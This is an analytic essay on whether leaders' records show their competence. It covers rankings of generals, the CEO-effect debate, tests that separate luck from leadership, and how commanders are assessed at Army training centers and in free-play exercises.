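Arsht's model uses the size of the two armies to estimate the chance that an average general would have won each battle in a given commander's place. A general who wins gets 1 point minus that chance, and a general who loses gets minus that chance. At Borodino in 1812, Napoleon had slightly more troops than the Russians under Mikhail Kutuzov, and the ranking counts the battle as a French victory. If an average general had a 51 percent chance of winning in Napoleon's place and a 49 percent chance in Kutuzov's, Napoleon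 gets 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 and Kutuzov gets 0 − 0.49 = −0.49. A general's final score is the sum of his scores from each battle, and Napoleon's is the highest.

The model is fairer than counting victories, since it gives a general little credit for winning with a much larger army. But its data come from Wikipedia, which covers famous wars better than obscure ones, and many of the troop numbers for old battles are rough estimates. The model also doesn't account for differences in training, terrain and equipment, so a general with unusually good soldiers gets credit for their quality.

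Another problem is that the totals grow with the number of battles fought. In evenly matched battles a win is worth 0.5 and a loss −0.5, so someone who wins all four of their battles scores 2. An average general who fights 36 such battles has about a 1 in 5 chance of scoring 3 or more by luck alone. The list therefore partly measures who had the chance to fight often. (Long careers also produce the worst scores, for the same reason.)

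Using the average score per battle instead creates the opposite problem. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) plotted the record of every head coach in the history of the US National Football League (NFL). The coaches with the best and worst averages had mostly coached for only one or two seasons, which was too little time for their luck to even out.

Berry and Fowler suggest a better way to judge an outstanding record. They simulated leagues in which all coaches were equally good and counted how often the luckiest coach matched a real coach's record. Adam Walsh, who coached the Rams in 1945, had the best first season on record. At least one coach did as well in 62 percent of the simulations. Walsh had a poor second season and never coached at that level again.

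By contrast, Bill Belichick's first 17 seasons with the New England Patriots are very hard to attribute to luck. After adjusting for opponents and home advantage, his teams were 18 percentage points more likely to win a game than an average coach's, and only 5 of 10,000 simulations produced a record as good over that many seasons. When Berry and Fowler used only the start of each coach's career, they needed at least five seasons to conclude that any coach's record was probably not luck. Five seasons include dozens of games, more than the number of battles most generals fight in a lifetime.

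Like Groves's test of five straight victories, Arsht's ranking counts battles rather than wars. Napoleon occupied Moscow after Borodino, but the Russians refused to make peace, and he lost most of his army in the retreat. The model still gives Napoleon 0.49 for the battle and penalizes Kutuzov, whose army survived to pursue the French out of Russia.

### How much do chief executives matter?

Companies report their results every year in a standard form, so researchers can study thousands of chief executives. For more than forty years they have tried to measure the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in company performance associated with who is chief executive.

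The usual method is variance decomposition. Researchers collect results for many companies over many years, most often return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of what the company owns. They estimate how much of the variation is associated with the year, the industry and the company, then how much more they can account for by adding the identity of the CEO. This additional share is the CEO effect. Suppose a company's industry, its history and the state of the economy predict a return of 6 percent. A CEO who delivers 6 percent adds nothing to the effect, while one who consistently delivers 9 percent or 3 percent adds to it. Because the effect includes differences in either direction, it would also be large if half of all CEOs performed far worse than predicted.

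In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza showed that this method produces a CEO effect even where there can't be one. Using real data, he attributed 17.7 percent of the variation in company results to CEOs, much like earlier studies. When he replaced every company's results with random numbers but kept the same list of companies and CEOs, the CEO effect was still 13.3 percent. He concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 percent of the variation could clearly be distinguished from chance.

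The random numbers produce an effect because most CEOs serve only a few years. The average of a few random numbers is rarely exactly the company's long-run average, and the method counts the difference as the CEO's doing. In pure noise, the expected size of this false effect depends only on how many CEOs and observations there are:

false CEO effect ≈ (number of CEOs − number of companies) / (number of yearly results − 1)

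*Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) repeated Fitza's analysis with 3,627 CEOs, 1,399 companies and 20,348 yearly results. The formula gives (3,627 − 1,399) / (20,348 − 1), or about 11 percent, which matches the paper's result. Fitza's figure was higher because he included CEOs who served for only one year, and the method always fits a single result perfectly.

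Quigley and Graffin object to how Fitza used the false effect he found in random data. They point out that adjusted R-squared, a standard correction, reduces that effect to zero but leaves an effect of 13.0 percent in the real data. They also used a multilevel model, which groups CEOs within companies and companies within industries.

| Analysis | CEO effect in real data | CEO effect in random numbers |
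| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitza's 2014 study | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, same method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, with the standard correction | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza's critics are right that he subtracted too much. His simulated results were all noise, but in the real data only about 54 percent of the variation is left after the correction, so noise can create a false effect only about half as large. Subtracting roughly 6 percentage points instead of 11 would leave about 12 of the original 18 percentage points.

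But this only deals with luck that varies independently from year to year. Fitza's reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), argues that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. Quigley and Graffin had already conceded that they could not rule out luck that coincides with a CEO's time in office. For example, a new CEO may benefit from a predecessor's product, or inherit a scandal, as Mary Barra did with General Motors' faulty ignition switches.

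The CEO effect measures how widely CEOs' results are spread, and such luck adds to the spread if it is unrelated to skill. For example, if differences in skill produce a variance of 10 and lasting luck produces a variance of 5, the CEOs' results will have a variance of 15, and the method will count all of it as the CEO effect. Quigley and Graffin expect the luck to cancel out over many CEOs, because it makes some good ones look ordinary and some ordinary ones look good, but that would be true of an average, not of a measure of spread. So 21.8 percent is probably too high, though this argument doesn't show by how much.

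In the older method, the estimate also depends on the order in which researchers add the factors. When Quigley and Graffin entered the CEO first instead of last, the CEO effect rose from 18.0 to 52.8 percent, because it then included the lasting strengths and weaknesses of the companies themselves.

Other research has not settled the argument. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*, also found a large effect, and a 2022 replication with a much larger sample generally confirmed it. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) found that the effect had grown substantially over 60 years of data. But a replication that uses the same method can repeat its mistakes. Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO effect through a machine learning lens*, point out that virtually all earlier studies measured how well CEOs explain the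 same results used to fit the model. That does not show whether a CEO's past results predict later ones, which is more useful for a company to know when hiring.

### Testing for leadership by shuffling the leaders

Berry and Fowler designed a test that allows for both lasting trends and yearly luck. They first measure how well the leaders' actual terms account for the results. Then they repeatedly shuffle the order of the leaders within each company, country or team, keeping each leader's time in office the same length, and measure the fit after each shuffle. If leaders matter, results should tend to change when the leader actually changes, so the true order should fit better than most of the shuffled ones.

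Suppose a company earns 4 percent a year for two years under one CEO and then 10 percent for a year under another. The CEOs account for all of the variation in earnings, since earnings are constant under each. If we reverse the order of their tenures but leave the earnings in place, the one-year CEO is matched with the first year's 4 percent and the two-year CEO with the 4 and 10 percent that follow. The CEOs then account for only a quarter of the variation. One company is too few to draw a conclusion from, but if the true order consistently fit better across hundreds of companies, that would be good evidence that leaders matter.

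The shuffling is needed because a good fit alone can mean very little. In large American cities, the mayors' actual terms seem to account for 60.8 percent of the variation in employment, but randomly shuffled terms account for 60.6 percent on average. Local economies go through long good and bad periods, so whoever is mayor during one will seem to have caused it.

| Leaders | Outcome | Estimated share of variation due to leaders | Chance of so good a fit if leaders were all equal |
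| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National leaders, all countries | Economic growth | 24% | 0.3% |
| National leaders, lasting autocracies | Economic growth | 23% | 5.3% |
| National leaders, lasting democracies | Economic growth | None found | 50.6% |
| US governors | Property crime | 18% | 3.8% |
| US mayors | Property crime | None found | 71.8% |
| CEOs | Return on assets | None found | 41.1% |
| Coaches in six US sports leagues and college divisions | Games won | 21% to 30% | At most 1.5% |

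National leaders have a large effect on economic growth, which is about 1.5 percentage points a year higher under a leader one standard deviation better than average. Governors affected how much revenue their states raised and how much federal aid they received, but showed little sign of affecting income or employment.

Berry and Fowler tested whether CEOs affect nine outcomes and found a statistically significant effect on only one, how much cash the company held. Nine tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have a good chance of producing at least one false positive, so this is weak evidence.

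Berry and Fowler's result is hard to reconcile with Quigley and Graffin's estimate of 21.8 percent. In Berry and Fowler's simulations, the test usually detected leader effects of 15 percent and almost always detected effects of 25 percent, and they had more data on CEOs than on national leaders. But the test would often miss an effect of 5 percent, so their result is compatible with Fitza's lower estimate. CEOs probably make some difference to profits, but the difference seems too small, or too hard to separate from other influences, for past profits to be a good guide to an individual's ability.

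The test compares leaders only with each other, so its results don't show that anyone could run a large company. If boards hire carefully, all the leaders may be about equally good, which is range restriction again. Berry and Fowler offer the same explanation for democracies, where elections may weed out the worst candidates. The test also assumes that leaders affect results only while they are in office, so a CEO whose best investment pays off five years after retirement gets no credit for it.

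Teams fire coaches after bad seasons, which could have created the link between coaches and results in the findings on coaches even if coaches made no difference. When Berry and Fowler simulated this using the actual firing rates, the rate of false alarms stayed close to the intended 5 percent, with a maximum of 8.5 percent.

The coaches are the most relevant group for strategic competence, because they have limited resources and face opponents who are trying to beat them. Differences between such leaders show up in results when they compete often, under fixed rules, and with a clear winner, none of which is true of a general's career.

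### When the best results come from the biggest risks

Picking the candidate with the best results can also favor people who take big risks. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March, in which many firms compete and each firm's performance has its own average and variation. As the number of competitors grows, the firm whose results vary most becomes more likely to finish first, whatever its average. Weak competitors then have a reason to take excessive risks, since they have no other way to finish first.

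Suppose 100 steady managers score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 5, and ten reckless managers score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 20. About 50 steady managers and 3 reckless ones will score above 60, so a manager with a good score is probably steady. But very few steady managers will score above 75, while about one in ten reckless managers will. Nearly nine out of ten scores above 75 will therefore come from reckless managers, who are worse on average. An organization that hires the top performer would usually do better to choose someone with merely good results.

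The same could happen with generals who become famous for a daring victory. But a commander with the weaker army may be right to gamble if any cautious campaign would fail, so a selector has to consider what the alternatives were. The commander's whole record would also help, because someone who gambles recklessly will usually lose badly at some point if they get enough chances. Army evaluations may instead favor cautious officers, because those who avoid visible failure give superiors little to criticize.

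### What records are good for

A record is better evidence of how people behave than of how well they choose strategies. By the time officers compete for command of a battalion, many supervisors have watched them deal with real soldiers, accidents and deadlines over more than fifteen years. A false impression is much harder to keep up for that long than for a few days of tests.

Using several raters also partly makes up for the unreliability of each. Two supervisors who rate the same person often disagree, especially when the rating has consequences. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* found that ratings of contextual performance, such as helping colleagues and following rules, had a reliability of 0.56 when collected only for research, but 0.36 when used in administrative decisions. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five independent ratings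 with a reliability of 0.36 would have a reliability of about 0.74. Five evaluations in an Army file are still much better than one, though they won't quite reach this figure because the raters see the officer in different jobs and the cap distorts their ratings.

Supervisors can agree about an officer and still all miss behavior that none of them saw. For example, an officer may treat superiors well and subordinates badly. Several board members GAO interviewed wanted to add the views of peers and subordinates to the file. Boards already see awards, education records and any adverse information, so a file can reveal serious misconduct if somebody reported it.

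The file contains much less about how an officer handles an intelligent opponent, because most peacetime jobs don't involve one. For decades, promotion to general or admiral depended on the career record. In September 2026, the Pentagon announced that colonels and Navy captains seeking their first star would also have to make decisions about a military problem under pressure (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon adds new 'warfighter' evaluation for officers seeking first star*).

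## Dedicated opposing forces at training centers

The U.S. Army has kept a standing opposing force since 1981 at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, known as Blackhorse, has played the enemy there since 1994. A visiting unit, usually a brigade of several thousand soldiers, comes for about a month to fight the regiment. Blackhorse officers described their current methods in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute.

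### One brigade's month in the desert

In April 2019 the visiting unit was the 2nd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Cavalry Division, with more than 4,000 soldiers and airmen under Colonel Jeremy Wilson. Petry (2019) wrote *Black Jack brigade certified at NTC* for the brigade's own public affairs office, so the account is favorable.

The brigade started in a camp in the fictional country of Atropia, where it collected equipment and fitted its laser gear. Wilson held a joint press conference with the Atropian governor. Diplomacy failed, neighboring Donovia's army crossed the border, and the brigade moved into "the Box", where the battles take place. This phase shows whether a commander and staff can get thousands of people and vehicles ready on time. It shows little about how the commander chooses aims, because the scenario had already specified the enemy and what the brigade had to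 defend.

About two weeks of simulated combat followed. Soldiers and vehicles carry the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System, which replaces ammunition with laser beams. GAO's *Army Training* (1986) explains that the system immediately signals to both sides when a shot has killed or nearly killed its target. Commanders see the losses an order causes during the battle. The system records who hit whom, but not why a tank company was in the wrong place, or whether the brigade commander, a subordinate or a late radio message was to blame.

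Observers capture some of what the sensors miss. In the mid-1980s the National Training Center had 126 observers, along with recordings of radio traffic, a camera on a mountain and eight mobile cameras. The center's operating procedures (2025) call observers "observer coach/trainers". An observer who stays with a unit can hear an order and knows roughly what information the commander had, so the observer's account comes much closer to recording a decision than any sensor does. But observers also know how the battle ended, which exposes them to outcome bias.

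The Army Research Institute, which does psychological research for the Army, studied how well observers' ratings work for platoons, which are units of a few dozen soldiers. *Relationships of Leadership Competence With Leader and Unit Performance Effectiveness* (Tremble, 1992) found that platoons did better in their missions when observers rated their leaders higher on skills such as planning and communication. This is weak evidence, because the same observers often rated both the leaders and the missions. However, ratings that platoon members gave their leaders at their home base, before the missions, also correlated with success.

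The ratings were less useful for distinguishing between skills or between leaders. Leaders rated highly on one skill tended to be rated highly on the rest, and the ratings of a platoon's leader and its sergeant were also correlated. Observers could apparently recognize a good platoon more easily than they could identify who or what made it good. Identifying this should be even harder in a brigade, which has far more leaders.

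After each battle the unit holds an after-action review, a structured discussion of what it planned, what happened and why. Observers pick out turning points and replay them on a map display, so officers can see what their decisions led to. In the 1980s units also took home map overlays, videotapes of the reviews and a diagnosis of their weaknesses to guide later training. The reviews are probably the center's best record of a commander's reasoning, if the commander speaks honestly, but they can't show what a different commander would have done with the same brigade.

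Wilson said at the end that the brigade had exceeded expectations in every measurable area and challenged the opposing force in every mission. Petry doesn't report how many battles the brigade won.

### Why the opposing force usually wins

The best-known explanation comes from Colonel John Rosenberger, who commanded the regiment in the late 1990s. In *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 1*, he says the regiment won almost every battle with equipment from the 1960s and 1970s, even though about 40 percent of its soldiers left each year, as in the rest of the Army. If so, neither better technology nor a permanent core of veterans can explain its record.

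Rosenberger credits the regiment's training. Its tanks, infantry, artillery and engineers lived and trained together, while visiting brigades were temporary collections of units that had rarely worked as a team. The regiment practiced a few basic drills until everyone met the standard, and it fought a new opponent every month. Everyone had to pass written and oral exams, an apprenticeship and practical tests before fighting or leading in the regiment. The Army required nothing similar of the battalion and brigade commanders it sent to Fort Irwin.

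The regiment also prepared more thoroughly for each battle. According to *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 2*, its staff tested three or four possible plans against the enemy's likely moves before writing an order. *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 3* describes the rest of the process. After receiving the order, the subordinate commanders took a ten-minute break and then explained their tasks back to the regimental commander, who could correct any misunderstanding. The staff then fought the battle on a map. Seven or eight hours after the order, all the commanders walked through two or three versions of the plan on a large model of the terrain, while the chief of staff decided who won each clash. Finally, each unit held its own rehearsal with every vehicle commander present.

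These rehearsals taught everyone the commander's intent, a short statement of what the force must achieve and what success looks like, so units that lost their radios or leaders could keep working toward the same goal. Rosenberger says it was not uncommon for a junior sergeant or corporal to be leading a platoon or company by the end of a battle. The regimental commander mostly listened to the radio and made only one or two decisions during the fight, so an assessor who watched only the battle would have missed most of the commander's work.

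Rosenberger rejects the simpler explanation that the regiment knows the ground and gets more practice, but his own account relies on both. He calls the frequency of training "absolutely critical" and says that walking the terrain was the regiment's most influential training tool. Other sources give these advantages more weight. In *Applying the National Training Center Experience*, a RAND study, Goldsmith and Hodges (1987) attributed much of the opposing force's success at scouting to constant practice and familiarity with the situation. Readers who commented on Rosenberger's essay added that visiting units attack in predictable ways toward narrow objectives, and that the regiment's soldiers can go home to shower and sleep.

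One of these readers also said that the Army later reorganized its brigades as permanent combined teams, much as Rosenberger wanted, and that the opposing force still regularly beat them. If so, the lack of permanent teams can't have been the main reason visiting brigades lost. Another reader suggested sending the regiment to fight at the Army's other American training center, in Louisiana. This would be a good test, because if the regiment kept winning on unfamiliar ground, its success would have to come mostly from its training.

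The regiment's officers say it has only 40 percent of an armored brigade's combat power, but visiting brigades also fight without much of the help they could expect in a war. Sanderson, an Army major, notes in the 1996 study *Running Blind in the Desert* that they usually came without their division's cavalry, which would normally clear a path through the enemy's outer defenses, and without many national intelligence sources.

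### What a loss reveals

Sanderson reviewed records of 40 attacks by visiting units in the mid-1990s and found that only 4 succeeded, so a single loss to such an opponent is very weak evidence about a commander's competence.

Suppose that one commander in five is strong, and that strong commanders win 20 percent of their attacks at the center while the others win 8 percent. Together they would win about 10 percent, close to what Sanderson found. After a loss, the chance that a given commander is strong falls only from 20 percent to 18 percent, because most strong commanders lose too. After a win, it rises to 38 percent. Wins are more informative, but so rare that most commanders would leave without one, and a brigade fights too few battles for its overall record to be a reliable measure of its commander.

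The margin of defeat can distinguish between commanders who all lost. One brigade may destroy most of the defenders and run out of strength just short of its objective, while another loses its tanks at the first minefield. Goldsmith and Hodges had observers fill in a card after each attack. They recorded whether the unit had taken its ground, whether it had destroyed more than half of the enemy, 20 to 50 percent, or less than 20 percent, and whether it could still carry out another mission. They also recorded whether the trainers had changed the battle to make it more instructive. Trainers sometimes end a battle early or adjust it in other ways, and then the margin partly reflects their choices.

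A commander's decisions, particularly those made before the shooting starts, may be better evidence of competence than the margin of victory or defeat. Observers can check whether the commander sent scouts out early enough, gave them clear questions to answer and changed the plan when they reported back. A commander can do all this well and still lose to a better-practiced opponent.

### Scouting and successful attacks

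Goldsmith and Hodges used the center's records to study one such factor, reconnaissance, which means finding out where the enemy is and what obstacles protect it. They read the written reports on 113 battles fought by 17 visiting units in 1985 and 1986. They counted reconnaissance as good if the attacker had found the defender's positions and obstacles and passed the information on, even if the commander then ignored it. They couldn't tell whether reconnaissance was good in 17 of the battles. The results of the other 96 were as follows.

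| Attacker | Reconnaissance | Attacks | Succeeded | Failed | Standoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visiting unit | Good | 13 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Visiting unit | Poor | 50 | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Opposing force | Good | 28 | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposing force | Poor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Visiting units succeeded in 69 percent of their attacks after good reconnaissance and 8 percent after poor reconnaissance. The opposing force had good reconnaissance in 85 percent of its attacks, compared with 21 percent for visiting units. If visiting units had scouted well as often as the opposing force did, with the same success rates after good and poor reconnaissance, they would have won about 60 percent of their attacks instead of 21 percent. That would have closed about two-thirds of the gap with the opposing force, which won 79 percent.

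This calculation assumes that good reconnaissance causes success, which the data can't prove. Good units might be better at both scouting and attacking. Goldsmith and Hodges reply that most units had both successes and failures, and that the same pattern appears for the opposing force, whose quality hardly changed from battle to battle. They concede that this doesn't settle the matter. They also warn against comparing the two sides' scouting ability directly, because the sides had different tasks and constraints.

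The analysts also judged the scouting after the battle, using reports by people who knew who had won. Outcome bias has therefore probably made the link between scouting and winning look stronger than it is.

Sanderson's later study has the same weakness, since it rated reconnaissance partly by comparing the unit's mission with how the battle ended. Reconnaissance succeeded in 7 of the 40 attacks, and 3 of the 4 successful attacks followed good reconnaissance. In one battle, a unit lost 8 of its 10 scouts and broke through anyway. Most of the good reconnaissance came after the ninth day of training, which suggests that units improved during their stay.

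Visiting units as a group did not improve from one decade to the next. After the RAND study, the Army rewrote manuals, expanded its courses and gave scouts different vehicles. But reconnaissance succeeded in 21 percent of missions in the RAND study, 29 percent in a 1994 follow-up and 17.5 percent in Sanderson's study. Sanderson found that intelligence officers often wrote the scouting plan alone, and so late that the scouts had little time to prepare. Grossman (1994), in *Battalion-Level Command and Control at the National Training Center*, also found that battalion staffs had trouble making adequate plans and managing the preparation for battle. When unit after unit makes the same mistakes, the most likely cause is how the Army trains its officers, and the mistakes are of little use for judging which commanders are better.

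### What predicts a brigade's results

A brigade's results also depend on how prepared it is when it arrives at the center. Keesling and Ford (2002), in *Relationships Among CCF Performance, Optempo, and Mission Performance*, a report for the Army Research Institute, compared seven brigades that visited the center in 1989 and 1990. Observers judged that each brigade had succeeded in zero to five of a possible 12 missions.

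| Measured before or around the visit | Correlation with missions won |
| --- | --- |
| Lack of equipment hampered training | −0.93 |
| Realistic opposing force at home | 0.73 |
| Share of officers in place for at least four months | 0.63 |
| Miles driven per combat vehicle in the previous six months | 0.60 |
| Battalion-level commanders' communication, as their staffs rated it | 0.19 |
| Battalion-level commanders' decision making, as their staffs rated it | −0.15 |

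Keesling and Ford found that mileage and officer stability alone accounted for 91 percent of the variation in results. In their equation, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of officers in place is associated with about 1.6 more successful missions, as is driving each vehicle another 270 miles. A brigade commander has limited control over either factor, because the Army pays for fuel from its budget and moves officers through its personnel system.

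Commanders' decisions may still matter, because with only seven brigades, a correlation of −0.15 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. The study also had more than 20 measures to choose from, so a close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the study shows how a commander with a well-equipped, well-practiced brigade could look better than an equally able commander without those advantages.

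The Army told Congress that the center would objectively measure the effectiveness of units and weapons, and spent about $76 million on instruments to do so. GAO reported in 1986 that the recordings were too incomplete and unreliable for this. The instruments lost track of vehicles moving along valleys and trenches, missed some shots and kills, and showed some working vehicles as destroyed. Moving through low ground is often good tactics, so the data may have been least reliable for the units that made the best use of the terrain.

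Even with better sensors, analysts still have to decide what to measure. *Analysis of Organizational Performance at the US Army National Training Center* (Werner, Leone and colleagues, 2020), an undergraduate research project, used satellite positioning data to track measures such as how concentrated a unit's forces were. It did not yet include a measure of the unit's overall effectiveness.

### Training or testing

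In 1983 the Army's Combined Arms Center, which was responsible for drawing lessons from the exercises, successfully tested a way to measure performance in one of the eight standard battles. It never extended the method to the other seven. Officials told GAO that their predecessors may have dropped it because it looked too much like a measure of units' success or failure. They said the Army did not want to test or compare units because commanders might then try to hide their weaknesses. Other officials blamed a lack of resources.

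It is reasonable to worry that commanders would hide weaknesses if their results went on record. A commander who can fail safely might try an unfamiliar scouting plan, lose, learn why in the after-action review and do better two days later. If the loss went into the commander's file, it would be safer to use a familiar plan and say as little as possible in the review. The brigade would then learn less, and the Army's score would partly measure how well the commander avoided embarrassment.

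GAO found that evaluators at units' home bases often discussed weaknesses informally and left them out of the formal report. All seven battalions it reviewed did worse at the training centers than their home evaluations and readiness reports had indicated. A strong, independent opponent makes weaknesses much harder to overlook, but GAO's *Army Training* (1991) also attributed the gap to unrealistic conditions at the home bases.

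The Defense Department told GAO in 1986 that the center's primary mission was training and that data collection was secondary. Goldsmith and Hodges call the center "a training venue, not a testing course" and removed unit names from their data. The rule StrategyPage describes, which kept results out of promotion decisions, is consistent with that priority.

Officers describe the training centers as less forgiving. The Field Grade Leader's *Organizational Goals for NTC*, by a former second-in-command of a battalion, says that majors and more senior officers there "either get results or get exposed". The Company Leader's *Moments that Matter* says that units arrive believing failure is not an option, and asks what would change if it were. The Army itself blurs the line between training and testing. Wilson's brigade left Fort Irwin "certified" for further missions, and its operations officer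 called the center the only place that could truly test a brigade.

These are individual opinions, and they don't show how often a poor performance at a training center has ended a career. But even with a rule about promotion boards, a general can hear how a colonel's battles went and remember it when writing the colonel's evaluation. Like a formal test, this informal judgment gives commanders a reason to hide their mistakes, but it has no common standard or check on its accuracy.

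Rosenberger would prefer open testing. He thinks officers should have to prove their skill before they lead troops in battle, as surgeons must before they operate. His own regiment kept testing and learning separate. It tested its leaders before they took up their jobs, then let them learn from each battle. Other units could do the same if they had the time and money to practice as often.

### Drones and jamming

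The opposing force changes as warfare does. *11th ACR Evolves the Operational Environment* (Jernegan, 2016) reports that the force received its first tactical drone in January 2016 and used it to find important targets for artillery to destroy before a major battle. That year the force also experimented with cyber and electronic attacks, and with crowds of role-players who swarmed helicopter assembly areas.

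By late 2024 the regiment had more of these tools than it could easily coordinate. Its officers write in the Modern War Institute article that drones, radars and scouts produced more reports than a small staff could interpret, and that jamming could disrupt the regiment's own radios. The extra coordination threatened the simple, flexible plans the regiment had long used to outmaneuver larger brigades. After months of debate, it created Centaur Squadron, which combines scouts, antitank platoons, drones and jamming teams in one unit that operates ahead of the main force.

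Centaur's crewed vehicles cover a zone three to five kilometers deep, and its drones reach another five to ten kilometers toward the visiting brigade. When the brigade pushes forward, most of the vehicles withdraw, but the drone and jamming teams keep operating from among the defending infantry. A brigade that gathers its forces to break through a line of obstacles now risks attack up to about 15 kilometers back. The regiment's officers describe visiting brigades running out of strength before they reach their objectives, but give no count of wins and losses.

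The changes make the exercise more realistic but make commanders harder to compare. A colonel who lost in 2025 faced a different opponent from one who lost in 2015, and may have been the better commander. The Army can at least limit variation within a given period. In an undated briefing, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment says that the Army's training command set its doctrine and equipment and checked its compliance twice a year. The regiment also says that it had given up fixed patterns of operation, so visiting commanders could not prepare simply by memorizing its habits.

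### The level of war

The center measures tactical command. Its battles test whether a brigade and its battalions can find an enemy, concentrate against it and keep fighting for two weeks with little sleep. Rosenberger, who makes the largest claims for the regiment, says it focuses on the fundamentals of fighting "at the tactical level of war".

A rotation tests some operational skill, because a commander has to keep the brigade supplied and save enough strength for later battles. But the scenario sets the campaign the brigade belongs to and its purpose. Wilson could choose how to defend Atropia's border, but not whether it was worth defending, or whether to offer Donovia a deal or build up an alliance first. Hannibal would probably have done very well at Fort Irwin, because a two-week rotation is too short to include the years in which Rome raised new armies and drove Carthage out of Spain.

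## Free-play exercises

The scenario at Fort Irwin specifies what a brigade commander must defend and against whom. In a free-play exercise, the commanders on both sides decide more for themselves, and one can lose because the other came up with a better plan.

No real exercise is completely free, although a 2002 explainer in Slate says that free play "means anything goes". In the Department of Defense press briefing transcript *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), General Buck Kernan, who had just run a huge exercise, said he wished he had never used the term, because there are always limits on time and on where troops may operate.

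### Degrees of free play

It helps to ask four things about an exercise: who may choose, what the rules forbid, who adjudicates, and whether anyone may restart it.

The Marine Corps runs both scripted and fairly free exercises at its base at Twentynine Palms, California. Captain Michael Hanson, an infantry instructor there from 2017 to 2020, compares them in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021). In the scripted live-fire events, Marines attack targets that don't move or shoot back. Instructors make them combine mortars, artillery, aircraft and a ground attack even where one of these would be enough. Marines get frustrated with the "Titanium BMP", a mock enemy armored vehicle that survives several direct hits from the air until ground troops arrive to destroy it. Scripted events may be a good way to teach a technique, but they reveal little about a commander's judgment because the instructors have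 already made the main decisions.

In the force-on-force exercises at the same base, two groups of Marines fight each other and the instructors stop giving advice. A commander who loses every tank still has to accomplish the mission without them. Millennium Challenge 2002, which Kernan ran, was partly free play.

| | Scripted: live-fire events at Twentynine Palms | Partly free: Millennium Challenge 2002 | Largely free: force-on-force at Twentynine Palms |
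| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses | Instructors set the task and the method | The commanders at first, later mostly the organizers | Both commanders, within their assigned missions |
| What the rules forbid | Shortcuts that skip the skill of the day | Chemical weapons, most Red attacks at night, and more as it went on | Live ammunition, leaving the training area |
| Who adjudicates | Instructors, who also coach | A control group that could overrule its computer models | Controllers, who don't coach |
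| Restarts | Casualties soon return to "life" | Most of a sunken fleet returned | Losses mostly stand, with some partial resets |

An exercise with limits can still be a fair test if both sides know the limits beforehand and are affected about equally. Restarts often affect the sides unequally. In one 2019 exercise at Twentynine Palms, the scenario required enemy troops who had been killed to keep returning to play, while those killed in the visiting battalions stayed out until a partial reset. Remaining strength was therefore a poor basis for comparing the two sides' commanders, because it depended on these rules.

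Even the enemy commander at Fort Irwin is less free than the results suggest. Major General Dean Cash, who commanded the National Training Center there before working on Millennium Challenge, told the Department of Defense briefing that individual soldiers in the opposing force may act freely but their commander may not, because the commander has to create the right conditions for training.

### From an order to a ruling

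During free play at Twentynine Palms in the summer of 2019, simulated enemy artillery destroyed the same rifle company three times. Each time, the company had parked its armored vehicles close together, with the Marines inside or nearby. A strike like this goes through several steps, and the later ones depend more on human judgment.

An artillery strike in a free-play exercise can start with an order to find the enemy's infantry. A drone operator spots parked vehicles and reports their position, and the commander decides whether to fire artillery at them. Up to this point little depends on an umpire, because a real drone flew, the vehicles were actually in the open, and the commander chose this target over others.

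When the guns "fire", no shells land. Like the soldiers at Fort Irwin, the Marines wear laser gear, according to *Unlike Any Exercise* (Harkins, 2019). A laser can stand in for a rifle bullet but not for a shell that comes down from above, so a controller has to work out what the shells would have done. If there is time, the controller can determine whether the guns were in range, whether the coordinates were right, and whether the company had moved by the time the shells would have arrived.

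The extent of the damage is more a matter of opinion. Suppose the company has 12 vehicles. A controller who thinks each strike destroys half of the remaining vehicles will leave it with 3 after two strikes, while one who thinks each strike destroys a quarter will leave it with about 7. The same decisions by the commanders on both sides can therefore leave the company nearly gone or still able to attack.

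Finally, controllers have to decide which individual Marines have been killed. According to an article from the Marine Corps Association, Twentynine Palms has too few controllers to watch every small team, so they struggle to assign casualties accurately, and Marines feel like pawns on a giant chessboard. These errors probably matter less for judging a regiment's commander than for judging a squad leader, because errors about single squads partly cancel out. But if controllers generally overestimated how deadly artillery is, their errors would not cancel out and would favor whichever commander relied on artillery more.

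Written rules can remove some of this discretion. A July 1941 change to the U.S. Army's *GHQ Umpire Manual* (1941) required armies in maneuvers to lay practice mines that gave off smoke or some other visible sign when struck. It also forbade umpires to assess any effect for "assumed mines", so a commander could no longer stop a tank column just by announcing a minefield.

### The Marine Corps exercise at Twentynine Palms

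In 2018 General Robert Neller, then head of the U.S. Marine Corps, wrote that its main training program had to move beyond scripted live fire. He ordered a force-on-force exercise at the end of the program, starting in the fall of 2019. The Corps calls it the MAGTF Warfighting Exercise, after the Marine Air-Ground Task Force, which combines ground troops, aircraft and supply units under one commander. The Corps' *Tactical Training and Exercise Control Group* describes a six-day free-play exercise in which the group's instructors serve as controllers and umpires and rule on weapons fire and its effects.

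The two sides usually have similar capabilities, which makes the result more informative about the commanders than a brigade's battle against the experts at Fort Irwin. *Marines from around the Corps take part in MWX 2-23* (Bray, 2023) describes two regiment-sized forces fighting over about 1,200 square miles, with role-players as the local civilians. These forces were only loosely matched, because one regiment was a new type that the Marine Corps designed for Pacific coasts and islands, and it had to hold "maritime terrain" in a desert.

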